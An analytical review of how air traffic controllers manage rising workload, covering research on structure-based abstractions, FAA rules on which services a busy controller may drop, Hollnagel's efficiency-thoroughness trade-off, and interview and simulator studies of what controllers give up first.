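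The stack could just as well be the safer method, since it makes each aircraft's path more predictable. Losses of separation are too rare to test this, so an observer would need to measure something much more common, such as how long controllers take to notice an aircraft that has left its assigned height, or how many wrong readbacks they miss. Those measures could also show whether controllers who had dropped only secondary objectives still had as much attention to spare for unexpected events.

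## Interviews and observation: how controllers simplify the traffic picture

Sperandio found that busy controllers consider fewer variables, but this doesn't explain how they picture the traffic. To find out, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sat next to controllers at work and asked them. They concluded that controllers rely on the regularity of the airspace. Most aircraft follow a few routes, so a controller can think about one line of aircraft instead of ten separate aircraft. The researchers call this kind of simplification a structure-based abstraction.

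*The Impact of Structure on Cognitive Complexity in Air Traffic Control* (Histon, 2002) presents an early version of the idea. *Mitigating Complexity in Air Traffic Control* (Histon and Hansman, 2008), a report based on Jonathan Histon's doctoral dissertation, gives the fullest account. Histon and Hansman use "structure" to mean whatever organises the controller's environment, including radio beacons, sector boundaries and written procedures.

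### Watching, asking and checking

Histon and Hansman visited seven facilities in the United States and Canada, most of them en route centres. They interviewed 24 controllers, six traffic managers and three training specialists. They usually watched each sector for more than two hours, sitting beside the controller and listening through a spare headset. In heavy traffic they only watched, and they asked for explanations when the controller had time. The explanations therefore come mostly from quieter periods, although busy periods matter most for understanding how controllers adapt.

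The researchers checked what they heard against records. They plotted radar tracks from several days between 1998 and 2005 for more than 30 sectors and coded over 72 hours of radio recordings from six sectors. For example, controllers told them that they plan for an aircraft before it arrives. In the recordings, more than a quarter of all commands came within a minute of the aircraft's first call, which fits. The recordings came from hobbyists' radio scanners, so some transmissions were probably missing.

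### How the airspace enters a controller's thinking

Histon and Hansman divide structure into three layers. The bottom layer is a framework of airports, beacons, named points, airways and sector boundaries. Procedures form the second layer. Together, these two layers produce the third, which is the patterns controllers see on their screens, such as streams of aircraft and the places where streams cross.

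Some procedures are published. A standard arrival route into Philadelphia, for example, includes several turns, and a pilot flies them all after a single clearance. Other procedures are informal, such as one the researchers saw on final approach at Boston, where controllers repeatedly turned aircraft through the same sequence of legs, which they call a "trombone", although no document required it.

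Structure can reduce task demand before the controller does anything. In one Boston approach sector, a procedure keeps arriving jets at 11,000 feet and slower turboprops at 9,000, so a jet can't catch up with a turboprop at the same height. The sector's controller has one less problem to watch for, but some of the work moves to the controller who sends the aircraft there, who has to get each one to the right height first.

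Structure also affects how controllers think, because with experience they learn a sector's patterns and use them to build a simpler mental picture of the traffic. In Histon and Hansman's model, a controller who doesn't know the patterns doesn't get this benefit. For example, a trainee who hasn't learned that two streams of traffic never meet will keep checking whether they do.

Histon and Hansman call the complexity of this mental picture "cognitive complexity". They distinguish it from the complexity of the traffic, which is close to task demand, and from how complex the controller says the traffic is. Cognitive complexity also differs somewhat from workload, since a simple picture that needs constant watching can still be tiring.

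### Four kinds of abstraction

A standard flow is a recurring stream of aircraft along the same path. A sector over Utica, New York, had the same main east–west stream in radar data from 1998 and 2005. A controller who knows the stream can predict where an aircraft will turn, what its pilot will ask for and which instruction usually works, without working these out each time. One controller said standard routes made predicting positions "infinitely easier".

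A critical point is a place where trouble tends to occur, such as a crossing, a merge or a sharp turn. In one Boston sector, aircraft bound for Newark had to turn right near the boundary, and a late turn could bring them close to the next controller's airspace, so controllers paid particular attention to that spot. At a merge, the controller can reduce the problem to timing. If no two aircraft will reach the merge at about the same moment, the controller only has to check that each one keeps to its expected time.

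Grouping means treating several aircraft as one object, or as having the same characteristics. A controller may handle each flight level as a separate problem, or send four aircraft around the same side of a thunderstorm with one plan. Controllers also group aircraft by performance, for example by assuming that all regional jets climb slowly at high altitude. Grouping by flight level works less well when many aircraft are climbing or descending, because they pass through other groups.

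A responsibility abstraction leaves out work that belongs to somebody else. A controller can tell a pilot who sees another aircraft to stay clear of it visually, and then no longer has to track the distance between the two. Histon and Hansman point out a drawback: the controller doesn't know how the pilot will manoeuvre to stay clear, so it is harder to predict where that aircraft will be.

### Twelve aircraft and 66 pairs

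The number of checks avoided grows quickly beyond the eight aircraft of the Orly example. *N* aircraft form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve on unrelated paths form 66 pairs, but twelve in one landing sequence have only 11 gaps to watch. Checking neighbours is enough while the aircraft stay in line, because the third would get too close to the second before it could reach the first.

Dividing the aircraft by height saves less. The table also shows what happens when a thirteenth aircraft joins in the same way as the others.

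| Arrangement | Relationships to check with 12 aircraft | With 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated paths | 66 | 78 |
| Two heights, six aircraft at each | 30 | 36 |
| Three heights, four aircraft at each | 18 | 22 |
| One landing sequence | 11 | 12 |

Histon and Hansman estimate that dividing the traffic into two groups reduces the number of aircraft pairs to consider by more than 75%, but they counted only the pairs within one group. The controller is responsible for both groups, so the reduction in this example is about 55%. Histon and Hansman do recognise that every extra group is another problem to manage, and that dividing the traffic too finely would cancel the benefit.

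These counts, which Histon and Hansman use only as an illustration, show that the possible work grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft on unrelated paths, but only in proportion to the number in a line. They don't measure workload, since a pair of aircraft 100 miles apart and flying in opposite directions needs no thought, while a closing gap between two landing aircraft may need several instructions.

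### Aircraft that don't fit

If a thirteenth aircraft joins a landing sequence of twelve, the controller has one more gap to check. If it crosses the sequence instead, it could conflict with any of the twelve, so the controller has as many as 12 more pairs to check. By this count, one non-standard aircraft can add more checks than ten standard ones. In practice the controller can rule out most of the 12, because only the aircraft near the crossing point at the time matter, but ruling them out still takes attention.

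An aircraft on an unusual path also causes difficulties that the count doesn't include. The usual instructions may not work for it, and it may enter airspace where a neighbouring controller isn't expecting it, so someone has to make a telephone call. Controllers told Histon and Hansman that non-standard aircraft lead to surprises. Histon and Hansman also cite early results from an experiment by Li and colleagues, in which participants rated 86% of off-route aircraft as more complex to handle than a baseline aircraft.

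Controllers may stop offering shortcuts when they are busy partly because a shortcut can turn a standard aircraft into a non-standard one. Histon and Hansman saw controllers refuse requests for shortcuts and hold neighbouring sectors strictly to the agreed procedures, which kept the traffic predictable.

Bad weather can remove the structure altogether. Suppose a thunderstorm blocks the route that the twelve landing aircraft are following, and some crews want to pass to the left of the storm and others to the right. The controller may now have to consider up to 66 pairs of aircraft instead of 11 gaps. Histon and Hansman call this a "system shock". The controller has to go back to comparing aircraft pair by pair, the method for light traffic, when there are too many aircraft for it. The same can happen in an emergency, or when controllers in a neighbouring sector suddenly refuse to accept aircraft.

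The controller can recover some order by sending all the aircraft around the same side of the storm. That is harder when the controller and the pilots see different weather. Histon and Hansman describe en route weather displays that took six minutes to update, while the aircraft's own radar updated faster. A pilot might then ask to avoid a storm that appeared somewhere else on the controller's screen.

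Even when nothing disrupts traffic, relying on a standard flow can affect what a controller notices. Histon and Hansman argue that an aircraft that misses a standard turn stands out at once, because it is in the wrong place. But they warn that controllers who rely too much on the pattern may read an ambiguous situation as normal. This matters because en route controllers may need a minute or more to confirm on radar that a pilot is following an instruction, and until then they are working partly from expectation. Not checking some pairs of aircraft causes no problem while every aircraft stays in line, so the reduced safety margin becomes apparent only when one leaves it.

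### The Boston approach study

Published routes give traffic some order, and controllers add their own. Davison and Hansman studied this at the Boston approach facility in *Use of Structure as a Basis for Abstraction in Air Traffic Control*. They observed the final approach sector 15 times in August 2002, interviewed its controllers, and analysed 13 hours of radio commands and two days of radar tracks.

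They also started from the number of aircraft pairs a controller would have to check. Fifteen aircraft, which they give as a normal upper limit for a sector, form 105 pairs, and they estimated that a controller would have to recheck each pair about every 30 seconds to have time to act. That means checking 3.5 pairs a second while also talking to pilots, so controllers almost certainly use some other method.

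Controllers mostly kept aircraft on the recommended arrival routes, although the rules didn't require it. One explained that leaving the routes created a "snowball effect", since the new path broke other restrictions and needed coordination with other controllers. The one regular exception was for jets arriving through one entry point, which sometimes approached the runway from the left instead of the right, but only when traffic from another direction was light. This kept the number of merging streams at two instead of three. Controllers were therefore willing to change a route when doing so didn't complicate the overall pattern.

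They also gave most aircraft the same speed, usually 170 knots. At that speed, each aircraft in a line moves forward about a quarter of a nautical mile with each radar update, roughly every five seconds. The gaps stay constant, so a changing gap is easier to spot. Three controllers confirmed that they used a default speed, which depended on the runways in use. They assigned a different speed to close a gap or to open one for an aircraft from another stream.

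This is better evidence of deliberate simplification than the height instructions, which were almost all in whole thousands of feet. Controllers would use round thousands anyway because the minimum vertical separation is 1,000 feet.

Controllers kept some simplified information about aircraft performance where spacing depended on it, rather than reducing every aircraft to a position in a line. They distinguished propeller aircraft, older jets and newer jets, because older jets such as the Boeing 727 descended more slowly and propeller aircraft couldn't speed up enough to close some gaps. On departures, they used the airline as a clue to when an aircraft would stop climbing steeply. Sperandio's controllers may also have kept some simplified performance information when they seemed to consider only height.

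### Inferring thoughts from talk and tracks

None of these researchers observed an abstraction directly. Histon, Hansman and colleagues (2002) acknowledge in *Structural considerations and cognitive complexity in air traffic control* that researchers can study the complexity of a controller's thinking only indirectly, through observation and controllers' reports.

Each kind of evidence leaves room for another explanation. Radar tracks show aircraft in lines, but pilots follow published airways whatever the controller is thinking. The tracks therefore show that controllers could use these lines as an abstraction, but not that they do. Controllers do describe traffic in terms of flows, but that may be the easiest way to explain a busy screen to a visitor. They may also be unaware of the simplifications they use, as Histon and Hansman point out.

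Controllers' unprompted actions are more convincing. Some moved the data labels of every aircraft in a stream to the same side, which marks the aircraft as a set. Refusing shortcuts supports the same conclusion, although a controller might refuse one only because there was no room. Histon and Hansman don't say how many controllers did either of these things, and they did not try to rank the factors that controllers named. Hansman took part in all of this work, including the Boston study, so the studies do not independently confirm one another.

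Davison and Hansman called for an experiment to test whether structure helps, and Histon and Hansman ran one along those lines with 12 MIT graduate students. The students watched a simulated sector at 50 times normal speed and pressed a key when they saw a conflict coming. They saw three arrangements of traffic, each with 52 aircraft and six conflicts. In one, two streams crossed at a single point. In another, only one set of aircraft formed a stream, so conflicts could occur anywhere along a line. The last had no streams, and conflicts could occur across a wide area.

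The students detected conflicts earliest when the streams crossed at a single point and latest when there were no streams. They also missed more conflicts and raised more false alarms without streams than with the single crossing. About 90% of the students rated the arrangement without streams as the hardest, and half said it had too many aircraft, although all three arrangements had the same number.

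This is good evidence that ordered traffic is easier to check. It is weaker evidence about abstractions, because a student who just stared at the crossing point would also have done well there. The researchers asked the students to think aloud. Some talked about gaps in a stream and others named pairs of aircraft, which suggests that they were using different methods, but too few kept talking for the researchers to compare the two groups' results. The students also had no experience of the airspace, so the experiment couldn't test what controllers learn over years in one sector.

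### Using more structure as traffic rises

If structure saves effort, controllers should rely on it more when they have more aircraft. Histon and Hansman found some support for this in data that Howell and colleagues published in 2003 on how much farther aircraft flew through American en route centres than the shortest path required. The extra distance grew with traffic until a centre reached about 30% of its peak load, stayed level until about 70%, and then rose slightly.

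Histon and Hansman interpret the three parts of this curve as three ways of working. In light traffic, controllers treat aircraft individually and offer shortcuts. In moderate traffic, they leave most aircraft on the published routes, so adding more aircraft hardly changes the average distance. In heavy traffic, the routes fill up and controllers have to take some aircraft off them to make room. The curve combines data from many controllers across whole centres, so it can't show whether any one person switched methods.

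Büsing and Hansman (2005) looked for such switches in individuals. In *Air Traffic Control Operating Modes and the Management of Complexity*, they tested ten students and four trainee controllers in a simple simulator where two streams of aircraft merged into one. In order of priority, participants had to keep aircraft at least five miles apart, deliver them at the exit ten miles apart and at 300 knots, and give as many shortcuts as possible.

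The participants gave up these goals roughly in reverse order:

| Aircraft on screen | What changed |
|---|---|
| Up to about 5 | Most aircraft got shortcuts |
| About 7 to 9 | Shortcuts became rare, and the share of aircraft too close together at the exit rose from 10% to 40% |
| 10 to 15 | Losses of separation rose sharply, and from about 11 aircraft many left at the wrong speed |
| Above 15 | Participants dropped almost everything except the exit speed |

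The drop in shortcuts fits Sperandio's theory. Some participants seemed to switch methods with only three aircraft on screen, and others with as many as seven. Losses of separation did not increase at the switch, so it does not seem to have reduced safety.

A later report by Histon and Hansman, almost certainly on the same experiment, helps explain the other changes. The merged route had room for only about nine aircraft spaced ten miles apart, so participants could not have met the spacing goal in heavier traffic, however they worked. But the route could hold 17 aircraft at the five-mile minimum. Losses of separation increased with well under 17 aircraft, so lack of space on the route doesn't explain them.

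Büsing and Hansman had not expected the last stage, which they call "giving up". Above 15 aircraft, participants chose tasks by how easy they were instead of how important. Setting the right exit speed took one command per aircraft, and participants got slightly better at it while aircraft were losing separation. This goes against the prediction that people under load will protect safety and drop secondary goals.

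The result comes from a game that ran at ten times normal speed, in which a loss of separation set off a loud beep. It is also based on fewer people than the rest of the data. The later report left out traffic above 15 aircraft because not every participant had reached it, and those who did may have been the ones who had already fallen behind. Field researchers would have little chance of seeing the same behaviour in professionals, because American traffic managers get an alert when a sector is expected to exceed its aircraft limit and can hold traffic back before it arrives.

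## Written rules on which services may be dropped

In the merging game, the busiest participants stopped following the experimenters' order of priorities. American controllers also have an official order of priorities, which is in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), or Order JO 7110.65. This document contains the procedures and phrases that controllers must use, and its current version took effect on July 9, 2026.

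Sperandio had to watch controllers to learn what they would give up. The FAA order shows which ways of saving work a busy controller may use, who decides, and, in most cases, whether the pilot finds out.

### No workload exemption for separation

*Chapter 2. General Control* of the order requires controllers to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts (paragraph 2-1-2). A safety alert is an urgent warning that an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground, an obstacle or another aircraft. Controllers use their judgement to rank everything else. An unofficial online copy of the chapter includes a note that they should do whatever is most critical for safety first.

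The FAA gives pilots a fuller ranking in *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* of its Aeronautical Information Manual, the official guide to flying in American airspace. Separation and safety alerts come first, followed by other required services, such as telling the next facility that a pilot has declared minimum fuel. Additional services come last, and controllers must provide them only when their other work allows it.

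Under paragraph 2-1-1, controllers may depart from the order's procedures and separation minimums only when international rules or special agreements apply outside the United States, when another directive or agreement sets a different procedure, or when a pilot has declared an emergency and needs help. Heavy workload is not one of these exceptions. The FAA probably left it out on purpose, since the same paragraph does list workload as a reason for not providing additional services.

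The FAA used to distinguish less sharply between safety and efficiency. Its *7110.668 ATC Service GENOT* (2014), a notice correcting that year's edition, defined the primary purpose of air traffic control as preventing collisions, keeping traffic moving and supporting national security. Now only preventing collisions is primary, which is closer to Sperandio's distinction between principal and secondary objectives. The change may have made little practical difference, because the 2014 edition already gave first priority to separation and safety alerts.

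### A safety alert depends on noticing the danger

Controllers must issue a safety alert immediately if they are aware that an aircraft is, in their judgement, unsafely close to something (paragraph 2-1-6). They may not assume that a colleague has seen the problem. But the FAA tells pilots in *Chapter 4. Air Traffic Control* that it can't mandate these alerts, and that pilots can expect them only on a "reasonable, though intermittent basis".

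The two descriptions are compatible because the duty begins only once the controller is aware of the danger, and a busy controller notices less. Two aircraft approaching each other at 300 knots get five nautical miles closer every minute. If a controller checks that part of the screen every 20 seconds, they get less than two miles closer between checks. If the controller checks only once a minute, they may be five miles closer before the controller first sees them. If they pass dangerously close before the next check, the controller has not broken the rule on safety alerts.

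According to a note in an unofficial copy of *2-1-6. Safety Alert*, workload and traffic volume are among the factors that affect whether a controller could reasonably have noticed a danger. Workload can therefore excuse a controller for not noticing a danger, but never for seeing it and staying silent.

Software reduces this dependence on attention. Most radar facilities have a system that warns the controller when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. It automatically covers tracked aircraft flying under instrument rules, which include nearly all airliners. Pilots flying under visual rules, who navigate and avoid other aircraft mainly by looking out of the window, must request this monitoring.

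### Additional services are not all conveniences

The FAA tells controllers that additional services are "not optional" when the work situation permits. Controllers may be unable to provide them because of heavy traffic, a congested radio frequency, poor radar coverage, workload or higher-priority duties, or because they physically cannot scan the screen and detect the situations that call for them.

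One of the main additional services is the traffic advisory, in which the controller tells a pilot another aircraft's position, direction and, if known, type and height. Controllers issue advisories when they judge that two aircraft may come closer than the minimum separation or, where no minimum applies, that they are close enough to warrant one (paragraph 2-1-21). This does not apply in high-altitude airspace where everyone flies under instrument rules.

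The 2021 edition of the FAA's glossary also lists weather information, bird activity and holding pattern surveillance among the additional services. Controllers at Orly saved effort by sending aircraft to a stack. Under the American rules, if controllers who do the same become too busy, they may also stop watching whether the aircraft stay in their holding area. The aircraft would still be at different heights, but the controller would be less likely to notice one drifting out of the pattern.

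The FAA's additional services don't correspond to Sperandio's secondary objectives. A traffic advisory exists to prevent collisions, and dropping it can reduce the safety margin. Losing advisories matters most for flights under visual rules, because in much of the airspace controllers don't have to keep them a minimum distance from other aircraft.

### Permission to use less effort

Paragraph 2-1-3 lets controllers adjust their working methods to their workload. They should use automated procedures when workload, communications and equipment permit. When workload permits, they should also prefer "closed loop" clearances, which include both instructions for leaving the route and the point where the aircraft will rejoin it. An "open loop" clearance, such as an ordinary vector, leaves out the rejoining point. A busy controller who uses one may save a little effort now but have more to do in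 a few minutes, when traffic may be heavier.

Other rules give controllers fewer relationships between aircraft to watch. Controllers treat a formation as a single aircraft, and its pilots are responsible for staying clear of each other (paragraph 2-1-13). This is an official version of the grouping that Histon and Hansman found. The FAA also allows visual separation, which Histon and Hansman give as an example of a responsibility abstraction. Both methods require the pilots to take part, so controllers can't use them every time they are busy.

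Controllers may also omit explanations when they lack time. A controller who refuses a pilot's request must answer "unable" but has to give a reason only if time permits (paragraph 2-1-18). The same applies to explaining why a pilot must act immediately. Sperandio's controllers made their messages less redundant as traffic grew, and these FAA rules allow one way of doing so.

Controllers give priority to presidential aircraft only when traffic conditions and communications permit (paragraph 2-1-4). The rule giving an aircraft in distress the right of way over all others has no such condition.

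### What the pilot hears

| Duty | May a busy controller drop it? | Who decides? | Does the pilot find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | No | The FAA, in advance | Not applicable |
| Safety alert | No, once aware of the danger | The controller judges whether there is danger | Not if the controller fails to notice it |
| Traffic advisory | Yes | The controller | Not when the controller skips one, but usually when the whole service ends |
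| Vectors around other traffic, on request | Yes | The controller | Yes |
| Approval of a pilot's request | Yes, by refusing | The controller | Yes, though perhaps without a reason |

Pilots usually know when a controller refuses a request, because they get an answer. They are less likely to know when a traffic advisory is missing, since a quiet radio could mean that no other aircraft is nearby or that the controller is too busy to mention one.

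The FAA tells pilots that the controller has "complete discretion" over whether to provide radar traffic information. The pilot may not question the reason for withholding it, and the controller need not give one. This seems to conflict with the FAA telling controllers that additional services are not optional. Both rules make sense if controllers owe the duty to the FAA, which can ask why a controller said nothing, rather than to the individual pilot.

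Controllers must tell pilots flying under visual flight rules when a radar outage limits or removes their service, but no equivalent rule requires them to warn pilots when the service becomes less reliable because traffic has increased.

### A close pass without a warning

*Continuing Ed*, a 2002 article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes one pilot's experience of this. He was flying under visual rules and asked for traffic advisories. The controller agreed and gave him a code to identify his aircraft on radar. Another aeroplane then passed close by, and the controller said nothing. The pilot later asked a tower chief whether he should complain, but didn't say how close the other aeroplane had come.

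The pilot was responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft both before he called the controller and after the controller accepted him. He gained a second person who might spot a danger. When the warning didn't come, the risk fell on the people in the two aircraft. The other pilot also had a duty to look out, because the FAA requires pilots to see and avoid others whenever the weather allows, even under radar control. The controller would have done something wrong only if the workload had allowed a warning.

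The pilot could not have known why he heard nothing. The controller may have been busy separating other aircraft, may have missed the other aeroplane, or may have thought it would pass at a safe distance. It may also not have appeared on the radar screen.

If the controller had refused the request, the pilot would have known he was on his own and could have looked out more carefully or taken a quieter route. An accepted request may make pilots feel safer than they are. According to AOPA, many pilots on long flights regard the service as "another set of eyes", although the FAA's manual warns them not to assume that controllers will mention every aircraft.

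A service that lapses unannounced can be worse than no service if pilots look out less while they expect help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot without the service spots 80% of the aircraft that come close and misses 20%. With a controller helping, the pilot looks out slightly less and spots 75%, but the controller warns of 90% of the rest, so only 2.5% go unnoticed. If the controller becomes too busy to help and the pilot doesn't know, that figure rises to 25%. We can't tell from the rules whether pilots actually look out less when they are receiving advisories.

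The FAA makes the responsibilities of pilots and controllers overlap so that one can often make up for the other's failure. Pilots can do this better if they know when the controller has stopped helping.

### What an audit found

An audit by the FAA's safety oversight service found that controllers did not always issue safety alerts and traffic advisories when the situation warranted them, or use the proper procedures and phrases. The FAA reported this in *Duty Priority, Safety Alerts, and Traffic Advisories* (2010), a bulletin to controllers. The bulletin gives no figures for how often this happened or how busy the controllers were.

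It does describe three dangerous encounters. In one, a controller warned of traffic ten miles away, then looked away from the radar to answer questions from colleagues. When he looked back, two aircraft were passing each other. One pilot estimated that they were about 100 feet apart vertically.

In another incident, a military V-22 was flying at 12,000 feet towards an area where a small aircraft was climbing to drop parachutists. The controller warned the small aircraft's pilot when the V-22 was two miles away. At a closing speed of 300 knots, that would leave 24 seconds, while a warning at ten miles would leave two minutes. The V-22's pilot took evasive action and estimated that the aircraft had come within about 20 feet of each other, though the other pilot thought it was 100 to 150 feet. Controllers were conducting a handover briefing at the time, and one was training on the job.

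In the third, a Boeing 767 was descending towards an airport when a controller twice warned its crew about an aircraft below. They didn't see it, but they levelled off after their onboard collision-avoidance system showed it. They resumed their descent, and as they were changing to the next controller's frequency, the system issued an instruction to climb immediately to avoid a second aircraft. Neither controller had mentioned that aircraft, so the onboard system made up for the missing warning.

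All three encounters involved an aircraft flying under instrument rules and at least one flying under visual rules. The FAA chose them to make a point about warnings, so they don't show how common such encounters are. They also don't show that controllers drop warnings because of heavy traffic, since the distractions the bulletin mentions (a conversation, a handover briefing, training and a change of frequency) could affect a controller with only a few aircraft. Since July 2026 the FAA has required controllers to display a checklist throughout handover briefings, which may help with some of these distractions.

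An auditor can find a missing warning more easily than judge whether the controller was too busy to give it. The FAA may record radio calls and use them for investigations, training and evaluation, and the recordings would show that the controller gave no warning. Radar data could show how many aircraft were nearby. But the exemption depends on workload, and neither record shows how much effort the controller was making.

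The rules also don't show the order in which controllers drop additional services. Bird reports and traffic advisories have the same official priority, and the FAA sets no number of aircraft at which a controller may stop giving either. One controller could stop reporting birds at ten aircraft and stop giving advisories at fifteen, another could do the reverse, and both might be following the rules.

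## Studies of everyday work: efficiency against thoroughness

The FAA lets each controller decide which additional services to drop first, so researchers have to study ordinary shifts to find the order. Busy controllers may also put less effort into the checks that keep aircraft apart, which Sperandio did not expect, so researchers have to look for that too.

Erik Hollnagel, who described how people become reactive when time runs short, gave the best-known account of this kind of saving. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013), a presentation on air traffic management, argues that people practically always make an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off between the time and effort they spend preparing an activity and what they spend doing it. Thoroughness means recognising the situation, choosing what to do and planning it, while efficiency means getting it done. Controllers who are too thorough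 may run out of time to act or miss new events, and those who are too efficient may act on poor preparation and see only what they expect to see. Nobody can maximise both, and an activity with too little of either will fail.

In air traffic control, "efficiency" usually means short flights and low fuel use, but Hollnagel uses the word for how a person doing the work spends their own resources. In slides on the principle, Hounsgaard (2018) counts mental effort among those resources and calls an activity efficient if it uses just enough of them to be acceptable. A controller who sends every arrival to a stack therefore becomes more efficient in this sense, even though the flights take longer and burn more fuel.

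### Rules of thumb for saving effort

According to Hollnagel, people justify being less thorough by telling themselves that something looks fine, is not really important, or is normally OK and needs no check. They also tell themselves that a colleague has already checked it or will check it later, that there is no time now, or that this way is much quicker. Organisations have their own reasons, such as meeting production targets or reducing redundancy.

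These shortcuts are usually sensible for a controller. An airliner told to stop climbing at a given height nearly always does, and software or a colleague may catch the one that doesn't. Hollnagel illustrates the danger with a 1931 case in which a saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had worked this way about twenty times a day for three months, over 1,500 times, without being hurt.

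The rules of thumb come in no particular order, but Hollnagel later described an order in which people respond to too much information. According to *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences* (2019), they first look at everything less closely. If that isn't enough, they ignore some kinds of information, then sort the rest into cruder categories such as "safe" and "risky". After that they put items off, leave them out, bring in help where they can, and finally abandon the task or deny that there is a problem. Sperandio's controllers, who seemed to consider only height in heavy traffic, would be at the stage of ignoring some kinds of information.

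Hollnagel's main example from air traffic control is a message at Frankfurt. In the standard form, the controller tells an arriving crew that radar has identified them, clears them for a named route and approves high speed. This takes about 4.7 seconds. The everyday version takes 3.0 seconds. It leaves out formal safety wording, namely the identification and the words "cleared" and "approved", but includes the local greeting "Gude".

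Hollnagel estimates that an arrival needs about 14 transmissions, so fifty arrivals an hour need 700. Saving one second on each would save over 11 minutes an hour. But 700 messages of 4.7 seconds would take 55 minutes, not counting pilots' replies, so most of them must be shorter or go out on several frequencies. A single controller probably gains much less than 11 minutes. Even so, a shortcut that saves a second or two can be worth having at a busy airport.

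### Asking controllers how they cope

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has encouraged its members to study everyday work as well as accidents. Its safety magazine, HindSight, devoted one issue to goal conflicts and trade-offs (HindSight, 2019) and another to learning from everyday work (HindSight, 2020). According to the 2019 editorial, people tacitly accept trade-offs but rarely discuss them. Hollnagel attributes this to people making so many small trade-offs that they stop noticing them. These articles contain arguments and experiences rather than measurements, so they can't show how often controllers skip a check.

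In a normal operations survey, a method that the International Civil Aviation Organization published in 2008, trained observers sit with volunteer controllers on ordinary shifts. They record threats, errors and how the controllers dealt with them, and managers may not use the records for discipline. If the observers also logged the amount of traffic, they could see whether controllers miss more checks per flight as traffic rises. They would probably see fewer missed checks than usual, because people tend to be more careful when watched.

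The FAA has relied more on interviews. For *Air traffic control specialist decision making and strategic planning*, D'Arcy and Della Rocco (2001) held 100 semi-structured interviews about how controllers make decisions and plan, and about the roles of learning, memory and awareness of the traffic. Koros, Della Rocco and colleagues (2006) asked tower controllers about their strategies for *Complexity in Airport Traffic Control Towers*. Such interviews are a good way to learn controllers' reasons, but a poor way to learn which checks they have stopped making without realising it.

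The most detailed interviews on coping with pressure are in *Human Performance in Air Traffic Control* (Edwards, 2013), a doctoral thesis sponsored by EUROCONTROL. Edwards interviewed 22 en route controllers at the Maastricht centre for an hour each. They had between 1.5 and 31 years' experience, 15 had trained others on the job, and six were also supervisors. She first asked each to describe a recent occasion when they or a colleague had neared the limit of their performance. She then asked what signs went with particular pressures, including workload, fatigue and stress. None of her questions was about how controllers compensate for these pressures, but all 22 brought it up.

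The controllers said that under high workload they put safety further ahead of efficiency, went "back to basics" and controlled defensively. They also dropped pleasantries and asked the colleague beside them for guidance. All of this fits Sperandio's account. But they also described making quicker, less considered decisions, which matches Hollnagel's trade-off almost exactly, and talking continuously so that pilots couldn't interrupt. Talking continuously stops pilots from requesting shortcuts, but also from reporting problems.

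Tired controllers said they gave simpler instructions and kept larger safety buffers to give themselves extra margin, but they also listed making more assumptions and not hearing readbacks as signs of fatigue. When traffic was light, some let problems develop for longer or made situations more complex to relieve boredom, and they kept a smaller safety buffer. Safety buffers can therefore shrink in a quiet sector too, which neither Sperandio's theory nor a simple shortage of time would explain.

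Controllers can compensate only if they notice that they need to. One told Edwards that a controller who is having a bad day can "just adapt your working style", but that not knowing it could end badly. Several said that people become less self-aware under high workload and depend more on the colleague at the same position. At Maastricht, an executive controller talks to the pilots while a coordinating controller works alongside. The coordinator can see when the executive sits closer to the screen, talks faster, misses actions or repeatedly corrects instructions. A colleague can therefore often see that a controller is under strain, but not that the controller has skipped a glance at a climbing aircraft.

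Edwards's list can't show which savings come first, because the controllers did not say how many aircraft they had when each change began. Centre managers recruited the controllers, and people may also be readier to tell a researcher that they put safety first than that they stopped checking. This makes the controllers' admissions of less considered decisions and overlooked aircraft more convincing.

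### Which goes first, service or checking?

Sperandio and Hollnagel agree more than they seem to. Hollnagel accepts that thoroughness matters more than efficiency when people prioritise safety, and nothing in the Maastricht interviews suggests that controllers want to do otherwise. The two disagree about whether wanting to protect safety is enough to protect the checks it depends on.

The time saved is a good argument for Sperandio's side. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller needs 40 seconds to work out whether a shortcut is safe and two seconds to glance at an aircraft that should be levelling off. The controller can save two minutes by refusing three shortcuts or by skipping sixty glances. Refusing shortcuts is simpler and carries no risk of a collision, so a controller who still has shortcuts to refuse has little reason to skip checks.

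The feedback controllers get is a good argument for Hollnagel's side. A pilot knows at once when a controller refuses a shortcut, but usually nothing happens when a controller skips a check. If a particular check matters once in 2,000 flights (another invented figure), a controller who skips it 500 times has a 78% chance of never skipping it when it mattered. The controller will then conclude from experience that the check was unnecessary, much as the saw operator did. A controller can also skip a glance without deciding to, because another aircraft can take up the time.

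Both arguments would be right if controllers cut service at moderate traffic and cut checks only when there was no service left to cut. That sequence is plausible. If it is correct, the disagreement is about timing, and only records of both service and checks at each level of traffic can resolve it.

| What to record as traffic rises | Result that favours Sperandio | Result that favours Hollnagel |
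|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts offered and requests approved | They fall while checks on each flight continue | They continue while some checks lapse |
| Looks at an aircraft that should be levelling off | As prompt as in light traffic | Later, or missing |
| Wrong readbacks | Controllers catch the same share | Controllers miss a larger share |
| Checks that software or a colleague also makes | Controllers keep making them | Controllers drop these early |

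When counting skipped checks, an observer should include only those that are still needed. A controller who watches only the gaps in a landing sequence loses no protection as long as the aircraft stay in sequence. But the controller still needs to check every readback, and check that every climbing aircraft levels off at the right height.

Edwards also ran an experiment close to this comparison, with 29 students instead of controllers. They managed simulated en route traffic for about two hours, in alternating quiet and busy periods of 20 minutes. Edwards measured safety, the students' main priority, by the number of automatic alerts of an imminent conflict. The measures of service included the number of direct routes they gave and how quickly they took responsibility for arriving aircraft.

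| Period | Average direct routes | Average conflict alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Busy | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Quiet | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| Busy | 6.1 | 17.2 |
| Quiet | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Edwards concluded that service declines before safety. She based this order mainly on comparing students grouped by their ratings of workload, stress and so on. Direct routes and response times worsened in more of these groups than alerts did. But some groups had only one or two students, and comparing groups doesn't show what any one student gave up first.

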